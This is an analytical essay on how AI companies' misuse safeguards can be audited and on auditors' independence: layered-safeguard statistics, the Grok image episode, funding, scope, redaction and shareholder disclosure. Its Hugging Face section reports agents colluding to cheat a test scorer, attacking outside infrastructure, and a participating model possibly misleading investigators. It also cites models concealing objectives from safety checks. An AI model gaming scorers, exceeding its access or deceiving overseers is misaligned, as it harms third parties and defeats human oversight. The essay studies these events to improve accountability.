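A company might concede that each safeguard is imperfect but argue that an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose a classifier, the model's trained refusals and a monitor that searches the logs each miss 5% of malicious requests. If their failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, get past all three. With 10,000 malicious requests a day, that's about one a day. If all three miss the same requests, 500 a day get through, yet testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both cases.

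Some dependence between the safeguards is likely. A company may train its classifier and its main model on similar examples, so both may miss the same harmful requests. Even without shared training examples, if one language model misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, another often will too. Bans depend on detection, so if the monitor relies on the classifier's flags, a request the classifier misses never counts against the account.

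Safeguards that use different kinds of evidence should fail together less often. For instance, a check on a customer's identity doesn't depend on how they word a question, though a stolen account would defeat it.

An auditor can measure how often safeguard layers miss the same attacks by sending 10,000 attacks to each of the three layers alone and then to all three together. If each layer misses 500 and their failures are independent, one or two attacks should get past all three. If 100 do, the company can't multiply the layers' miss rates to estimate the combined rate. The result applies only to the attacks tested, because an attacker who knows about the layers can look for a technique that defeats them all.

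### What auditors have certified at this scale

The accounting firm EY has audited figures about harmful content on a service with billions of users. In May 2022, it gave its opinion on Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY had full access to the data and to dozens of staff, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*. The controls it examined included a procedure in which Meta computes each figure at least twice, using separate programs (Meta, 2022, outline of the audit's scope).

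Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), which includes EY's opinion, reports that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. For terrorist propaganda, which is rarer, Meta gave only an upper limit, "at most 0.05%". By the rule of three, a random sample of 6,000 views containing no terrorist propaganda would support a limit like that.

EY concluded that the figures were fairly stated in all material respects. But it explicitly gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how Meta identified and labelled harmful posts. If Meta's reviewers had missed half of the hate speech they reviewed, the published prevalence would have been half the true figure, and EY could still have reached the same conclusion. EY also warned that different but acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results.

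Meta also measured a "proactive rate", the share of the content it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. This was 97.7% for terrorist propaganda on Facebook. The rate does not measure how much of all such propaganda Meta detected, because it leaves out posts that nobody found or reported.

An accounting firm could probably give the same kind of opinion on OpenAI's prevalence figures today. To say more, the auditor would need experts to relabel a sample of requests, including some that the company had marked as harmless. That would catch frequent labelling errors but not rare ones. In the invented example, the classifier misses 500 malicious requests a day among almost a billion unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would almost certainly include none of the malicious ones.

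The European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines. Meta (2024) said its first audit found measures in place in every area covered and recommended a small number of adjustments. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports that Meta fully complied with over 90% of the 54 provisions, while EU officials were investigating how well it protected minors. The high compliance figure is consistent with the investigation because the 90% is a share of legal provisions, and a company can comply with most of them while a serious harm falls under one of the others. The figure also can't be converted into a rate of harm to users.

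On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing and reducing risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' wellbeing and public security (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list independent audits and access to data among the duties, but describe them as applying to ChatGPT's search function. They add that its 159.1 million search users in the EU represent only part of its use. An audit limited to search could miss someone who asks the model for help with an attack without searching the web.

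### Failures that were easy to measure

Some safeguards fail so often that it doesn't take millions of trials to detect the failures. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature that let the chatbot Grok alter photographs of real people, including by undressing them. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added further technical restrictions on 14 January, Newswav reports.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 were sexualised, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million. The group estimated that about 23,000 images showed children.

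With a sample of 20,000 images, the main figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by about 20% either way. Definitions matter much more than sampling error. The New York Times (2026) reviewed 4.4 million images from nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The campaign group's 65% also included men and children.

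Outsiders could make these estimates because Grok had posted the images publicly, as MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes. If Grok had sent the images only in private chats, only xAI would have had the data. Outsiders could check the fix just as easily. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images after X said it had restricted the feature. Testers who asked for sexualized edits before the launch would probably have seen the problem within minutes.

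Small tests can also expose a broken safeguard in a private product. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 prompts that its testers sent before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. If the alerts had worked even half the time, the chance of getting none from 12 accounts in a row would have been about one in 4,000. A single fault affecting new accounts could explain all 12 failures, so the test doesn't give the failure rate for all families, but it is good evidence that parents couldn't rely on the alerts.

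The same testers found that ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay. This finding is weaker evidence than the missing alerts, because a dozen failures can prove that a safeguard is broken, but one that passes a dozen tests could still fail more than 20% of the time.

### Which claims can be shown

An auditor with production logs and the current version of the safeguards could settle some claims with modest work, but no amount of testing can settle others.

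| Claim | Can an audit show it? |
|---|---|
| A safeguard is failing badly | Yes, with a few repeatable failures |
| It stops over 99% of attempts that use a known technique | Yes, with about 300 clean trials that fairly represent those attempts, repeated after each update |
| It wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless request in 1,000 | Yes, if people judge a random sample of blocked requests |
| A company calculated its prevalence figures correctly | Yes, as EY did for Meta |
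| Recognisable misuse makes up less than 0.003% of traffic | Yes, with a clean random sample of about 100,000 requests and a reliable labeller |
| Several layers together let through one attack in 8,000 | Only for the attacks tested, and only by testing the layers together |
| Fewer than one malicious request a year succeeds | No, because 11 million clean trials would still not represent attackers who adapt |
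| No universal jailbreak exists | No, because a search can find one but can't rule one out |
| A known share of misuse escapes all detection | No, because the missing cases are missing from the data |

An audit can't show that the claims that matter most for biological weapons are true, and a single successful attack with such a weapon could be a catastrophe. A company can still argue that the risk is low, but it has to rely partly on guesses about attackers, as the imagined developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does.

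The company can also promise how quickly it will respond when a safeguard fails. In the invented example, blocking the shared jailbreak after one day instead of three would cut the harmful answers from 3,000 to 1,000. An auditor can test this promise by trying a new technique from undisclosed test accounts and timing how long the company takes to block it, without needing to know what attackers will invent.

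## Whether auditors are free to find fault and publish it

An auditor may find a broken safeguard but be unable to tell the public. The company under review may pay the auditor, choose the questions, decide what the auditor sees, and approve the report before anyone else reads it. It could use any of these powers to avoid or soften an unwelcome finding without anyone lying.

### Who pays

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for more than a century, and the arrangement has failed badly at times. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the American energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. A partner who challenged Enron's accounts would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress changed the rules in 2002. A listed American company still pays its auditor, but its independent directors now hire the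 auditor instead of its managers. The auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge has to hand over to another partner after five years.

Researchers disagree about how much client fees distort financial audits. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors more often beat profit forecasts by a suspiciously small margin. The same year, Mark DeFond and colleagues found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. Both studies compared companies that differed in many other ways, which may have affected the results.

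A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence, though it concerned pollution rather than accounts. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to split 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the measurements repeated. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading over the limit, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

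Under the old system, a factory could influence its auditor without tying the fee to the result, because it could hire someone more lenient next time. OpenAI's assurance that its payments never depend on results therefore addresses only part of the concern. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show that a central fund would work without the repeat measurements.

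Anthropic has chosen to fund its own evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will red-team models and test safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic defends its choice on the grounds that no settled funding system exists yet, which is true.

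Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced that they would work together to sell Claude to large businesses and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on the same day as the evaluation partnership, would bar an evaluator from doing other significant business with the developer it evaluates.

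With pooled funding, every developer would pay into a common fund and a separate body would assign the auditors, so a developer that disliked a finding couldn't withhold the next contract. Governments could fund the audits instead, though government testers can come under political pressure. Rotation is a weaker remedy that requires an auditor to leave after a set number of years, before the relationship gets too comfortable. It is harder in AI than in accounting, because there are few qualified evaluators and each new one has to learn the company's systems. Requiring a new lead evaluator but not a new organisation, as American accounting rules do, would preserve more of that knowledge.

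### Who chooses the questions

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an investigation's scope matters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit known software flaws. It meant the tens of thousands of agents it launched to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

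On 29 July OpenAI agreed on seven questions with METR and Redwood Research:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the last one, which could have shifted some of the blame to the people who wrote the test. It turned out to be a fair question, because the agents that started cheating usually had impossible tasks.

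All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The period they covered ended on 13 July, and OpenAI says agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure over the following six days. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not say whether OpenAI should have been able to stop them, which is what auditors of safeguards would ask.

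Three researchers did the work over three visits of about two days each. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The researchers questioned how OpenAI had selected the transcripts, and told the company in a second private report that the data was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, partly overlapping the first set. To test the new set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor can use the same check whenever a company selects the evidence.

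The investigators couldn't test the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could check, for example, whether the model would have behaved as badly if its tasks had been solvable. To read the transcripts, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It sometimes described malicious acts too favorably, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

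Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident. OpenAI reports that it also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but advising a company is a different job from investigating it and publishing under one's own name.

To its credit, OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way and gave them more time and data when they asked. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. The agreement also let METR publish the scope and terms, so readers can see what the agreement left out. A better agreement would let the investigators add questions as they learned more, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits.

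### Who controls access

METR took no fee from OpenAI, although it used OpenAI's models for the analysis free of charge. In a footnote to the Hugging Face findings, METR says its work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but this is direct evidence that an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to be lenient with a company. Pooled funding would not remove that pressure, because the company could still deny the evaluator access in future.

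A company can refuse to be evaluated, as Anthropic did in September when it declined to submit a model to Britain's AI Security Institute. More often, a company gives evaluators part of what they want. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

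METR's next assignment at Anthropic was a much deeper study, lasting eleven weeks from 12 August to 29 October, of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with 18 days at OpenAI. Anthropic paid no fee but gave METR free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw staff surveys, staffing and computing data, and test results for both released and unreleased models. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

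Companies justify these limits mainly by the risk that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer from the company could discourage staff from speaking openly in interviews. The ban would be reasonable for individuals, but more harmful if it applied to whole organisations. METR last visited OpenAI on 15 and 16 August, during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, so a ban on organisations would have forced it to drop one of the two companies.

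One remedy is to agree on the auditor's access before the work starts, in a standard contract, or set it by law, and have the evaluator publish a list of refused requests. Another is to keep some auditors outside the company. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who see a lot with a larger group of outside auditors who see less but are more independent. An outsider who tests the public product with an ordinary account has no special access to lose, and could catch a badly broken safeguard that an insider was reluctant to criticise.

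### Who approves publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings, told Reuters that an evaluator may need information that a company considers crucial intellectual property in order to explain a risk.

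*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. That would be an improvement on its 2025 terms, which required evaluators to get its approval before publishing.

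The anonymous sources may have had their own interests in the negotiations, but Anthropic's answer confirms that it wants to approve some reports. If Accenture counts as a new firm, Anthropic would be paying its first embedded evaluator and deciding whether the public could read the results. A right to correct errors would address the problem that new firms don't understand the models, without giving Anthropic a veto.

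A few weeks later METR published the results of its work at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

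Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If its methods do speed up AI research, publishing them might help every developer move faster, which is a safety reason to redact them. But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from keeping them secret, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary.

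METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know they are mostly taking METR's word. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

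| METR's work in 2026 | The company's power over the text | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | It removed some figures and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30; the private version had over 100 |
| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication | It redacted nothing |
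| Assessment of research speed, November | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The strongest contractual power over publication went unused, while a weaker one was used to remove a great deal, so the contract alone is a poor guide to how much an evaluator can publish. The subject of the evaluation probably matters more, because a study of how a company does its research contains many more secrets than a review of a document's arguments.

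These powers haven't kept METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-accelerated research. One of its criticisms was that the report relied on a staff survey whose sample and questions were too weak to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic still invited METR in for the deeper study that summer.

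METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticised the next edition, from August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative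 than "less than two".

Nothing in the public version was false, so a reader of that version alone could not have noticed the problem. The case supports pairing a confidential full report with a public summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The auditor, having seen both, can tell the public if the summary is misleading without revealing confidential details.

Fixed redaction rules would also help. A contract could list the only things a company may remove from a report, such as customers' data, instructions for an attack or details of how it trains its models, so that the company could not remove a fact merely because it was embarrassing. The contract could also set a deadline for redactions and send disputes to a referee who has seen the full text.

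The rules should be easier to apply to misuse safeguards than to research methods. An auditor can usually say that a classifier let through three attacks in ten without explaining how the attacks worked or how the classifier was built. The main danger is that attackers will use the finding before the company fixes the fault. Software security has a well-tested way to handle this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and the maker can't stop publication. A weakness in a classifier might need a shorter or longer period, but the public could still learn immediately that a serious fault existed.

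### Personal ties

Some critics worry more about who the evaluators are than about contracts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing testing groups are too close to the leading companies. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left for METR.

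Critics also point to links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks. An auditor with friends at OpenAI might go easy on it, while one who already expects a catastrophe might read too much into weak evidence. METR doesn't clearly show either bias in its published work, since it agreed with Anthropic that the August risk was low but criticised the same report for understating how far things had gone. However, METR chose what to investigate and how to word its findings, so this work can't settle whether it is biased.

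METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to evaluate models. They have a point, since an evaluator with no connection to anyone in the field would probably lack the necessary skill.

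Other candidate auditors have conflicts of interest too. Consulting firms often sell other services to the AI companies, or to firms that use their models. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have a strong incentive to find faults, but they could also learn a rival's secrets.

Disclosure is the obvious first step, and Brundage and colleagues would make it compulsory for financial relationships. It should also cover close family and recent employers, because non-financial ties matter too. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI may be as reluctant to offend it as one who recently left. Long waits would make auditors harder to recruit, so they would make most sense for lead auditors, who have the final say on the conclusions.

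### Who checks the auditors

The White House accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialities, so a team might qualify to test cybersecurity safeguards but not biological ones. Established evaluators would be the natural choice to set up the programme, but they could be tempted to write requirements that kept newcomers out.

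They therefore propose that governments create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards needed government approval, and it could take away an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Auditors who followed good practice would also get some legal protection, so that a company could not easily sue them over an honest finding.

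Experience in accounting suggests that an inspector would find many inadequate AI audits. In 2023 the accounting board found that in about 46% of the audits it examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board tends to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But these firms had experience and detailed standards to work to, and AI auditors don't yet have either.

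An inspector of AI auditors could also check redactions. Each year it could read the full versions of a sample of published reports in confidence and say how often companies had removed something readers needed. This would give companies a reason to redact less, and the inspector would not have to reveal their secrets.

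## What shareholders can require companies to disclose

Shareholders in an AI company have no right to read its auditor's findings, but they have other legal ways to get information. More of the leading developers now have public shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June.

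### The investors' case and the boards' answer

Investors who want more disclosure argue that safeguards that haven't been independently tested are a financial risk. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways an AI failure can cost shareholders money, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower launches and lost trust among business customers. Morningstar advises investors to check Anthropic's listing documents for material safety incidents and for how the company tests and monitors its models.

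Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press that month, their central allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states are challenging what OpenAI said about safety as well as the harm itself, so an outside check on those statements might have saved the company money, though it might also have produced a document for the states to use in court.

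Boards usually answer that their committees already oversee these risks, that the company publishes reports on responsible AI, and that saying more would help rivals and attackers. The argument for secrecy is stronger against shareholders than against vetted auditors, because anyone, including a competitor, can buy a share. A federal rule, Regulation FD, also generally requires listed companies to make public any important information they give to shareholders, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential.

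Companies can reasonably withhold source code from shareholders to protect proprietary information. That concern is a weak reason to refuse them a summary, though, because shareholders' requests commonly let the company leave such information out.

The claim that existing oversight is enough depends on the company's own checks. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) describes two Microsoft investigations of the Israeli military's use of its technology. The first identified no misuse. The second, which began only after press reports, found that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. The group is campaigning against Microsoft on this issue, and the case concerns cloud storage more than an AI model's safeguards. But Microsoft's own checks did miss a customer's misuse until journalists found it.

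### Which developers have public shareholders

Most of the largest developers are now listed, but in several of them the founders can outvote everyone else.

| Developer | Listed? | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Yes | Founders, with 52.9% |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60.8% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Nobody has a majority |
| Amazon | Yes | Nobody has a majority |
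| SpaceX (xAI) | Since June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Founders, with 50.1% on most matters; a trust elects most of the board |
| OpenAI | No | A non-profit foundation, which appoints the board |

The founders of Alphabet and Meta own less than 20% of each company's economic value, but they hold special shares that carry ten votes each, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser that tells large investors how it recommends they vote.

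Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a more unusual arrangement. A company organised by the seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share, which earns no money but always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, and the founders' share can decide who fills the other seats. Outside shareholders therefore can't elect anyone to Anthropic's board unless the founders or the trust agree.

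After reading the original filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

OpenAI may be the next to list its shares. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentioned in September that two law firms, Cooley and Wachtell, were working on its offering. Until OpenAI lists, the public can't read an annual report from it or vote as shareholders.

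### What securities law compels

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Once listed, it files quarterly and annual reports. These documents must describe the material risks of investing in the company. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

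Investors can sue over a registration statement that contained a material falsehood or left out something the law required, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they prove that they investigated with reasonable care. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, counted 22 such banks on the cover of Anthropic's filing. Each had a financial reason to ask for evidence of the company's safety claims, though banks don't publish what they check.

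Later statements get more protection. Under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, investors must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that leaving out a fact breaks this rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

Such a case cost Alphabet $350 million. In March 2018 Google discovered a software fault that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued, a federal appeals court let the lawsuit go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled it in 2024. An AI company takes a similar risk if it warns that someone "could" defeat its classifiers when it knows that someone already has.

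Investors have also begun to sue over claims about AI. In June 2026, a group of them accused Microsoft of misleading the market with rosy claims about its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI, as Okemwa (2026) reports in *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*. The suit is about sales, but the same law would apply to a false statement about safeguards.

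Securities law makes companies careful about their public statements but requires them to disclose little about safeguards. Courts tend to dismiss complaints about vague promises, such as a commitment to responsible AI, because no reasonable investor relies on them. A precise claim, such as Anthropic's statement that a classifier blocks a jailbreak in over 99% of cases, is much easier to prove false, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish fewer figures. Requiring every developer to publish the same few figures would remove the incentive to withhold them.

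### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's first public S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, has about 69,800 words on risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares it with other technology listings and reports 15,600 words on risks in Meta's.

Some of the warnings concern safeguards directly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as warning that people may use its models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Its models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could put vulnerabilities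 into its systems. The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

If a company says its measurements may be getting less reliable, an auditor should ask which ones and since when.

Anthropic also updated the filing as events changed. On 2 November it added that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Rijo reports. On 10 November it amended the filing again to say that it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Voluntary safety reports are rarely corrected within eight days, but Anthropic was about to sell shares, and an out-of-date statement could have made it liable to everyone who bought them.

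Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing was. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

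Chakravorti's complaint is fair, but it is about the law. A prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares, so harm to anyone else belongs in it only if that harm could also hurt the company. A company can warn investors that people may misuse its models without saying how often they do, or how often its safeguards stop them.

No independent party has to confirm the risk warnings either. An accounting firm audits the annual accounts, but its opinion doesn't cover the risk disclosures. The cover of the Anthropic filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

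### Inspecting the company's records

Shareholders in a Delaware company such as Anthropic can ask to inspect some of its records. They must have a proper purpose, and investigating possible wrongdoing counts if they can show a credible basis for suspecting it. They usually want to know whether directors ignored warnings, which could breach their legal duties. If the company refuses, a court can order it to comply.

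Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can now normally get only formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received for meetings. If the company has kept proper minutes, shareholders will find it difficult to get anything more, such as particular emails. The company can also require them to keep what they receive confidential.

If a newspaper reported that a company had launched a model after its own testers found a universal jailbreak, a shareholder could probably obtain the slides that managers showed the board about the launch and the minutes recording what the directors asked. The shareholder could not obtain the testers' transcripts or the classifier's code unless someone had put them before the board. Inspection can therefore help shareholders learn what directors knew, but it is a poor way to find out whether a safeguard works. It also happens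 after the launch, and the shareholder has to pay a lawyer. Different rules apply to Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas.

### Shareholder proposals and how they have fared

Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a shareholder can put a proposal of up to 500 words on the ballot for a listed company's annual meeting. Holding $2,000 of the company's stock for three years is enough to qualify. The company can exclude a proposal if, for example, it deals with ordinary business, would micromanage the company, or covers something the company has already substantially done.

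Nearly all shareholder proposals are requests. In Delaware and most other states, the directors run the company, so an order to hire a safety auditor might not be a proper subject for a shareholder vote. A board can legally ignore a request even if it wins 90% of the vote. Attanayake (2026), in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*, notes that companies can still feel pressure to take proposals seriously. Directors who ignore a majority may lose votes at their next election.

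The table gives results for AI-related proposals. The figures for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta come from Glass Lewis, and those for Microsoft from Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

| Company | What shareholders asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | All AI proposals, on average | 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025, 7.6% in 2026 |
| Amazon | A report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 |
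| Alphabet | A similar report | 7.4% in 2026 |
| Meta | A similar report | 6.9% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | An assessment of the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | 12.4% in 2025, 12.3% in 2026 |
| Meta | The same assessment | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% in 2026 |
| Amazon | An advisory council on AI that represents workers' interests | 0.001% in 2026 |
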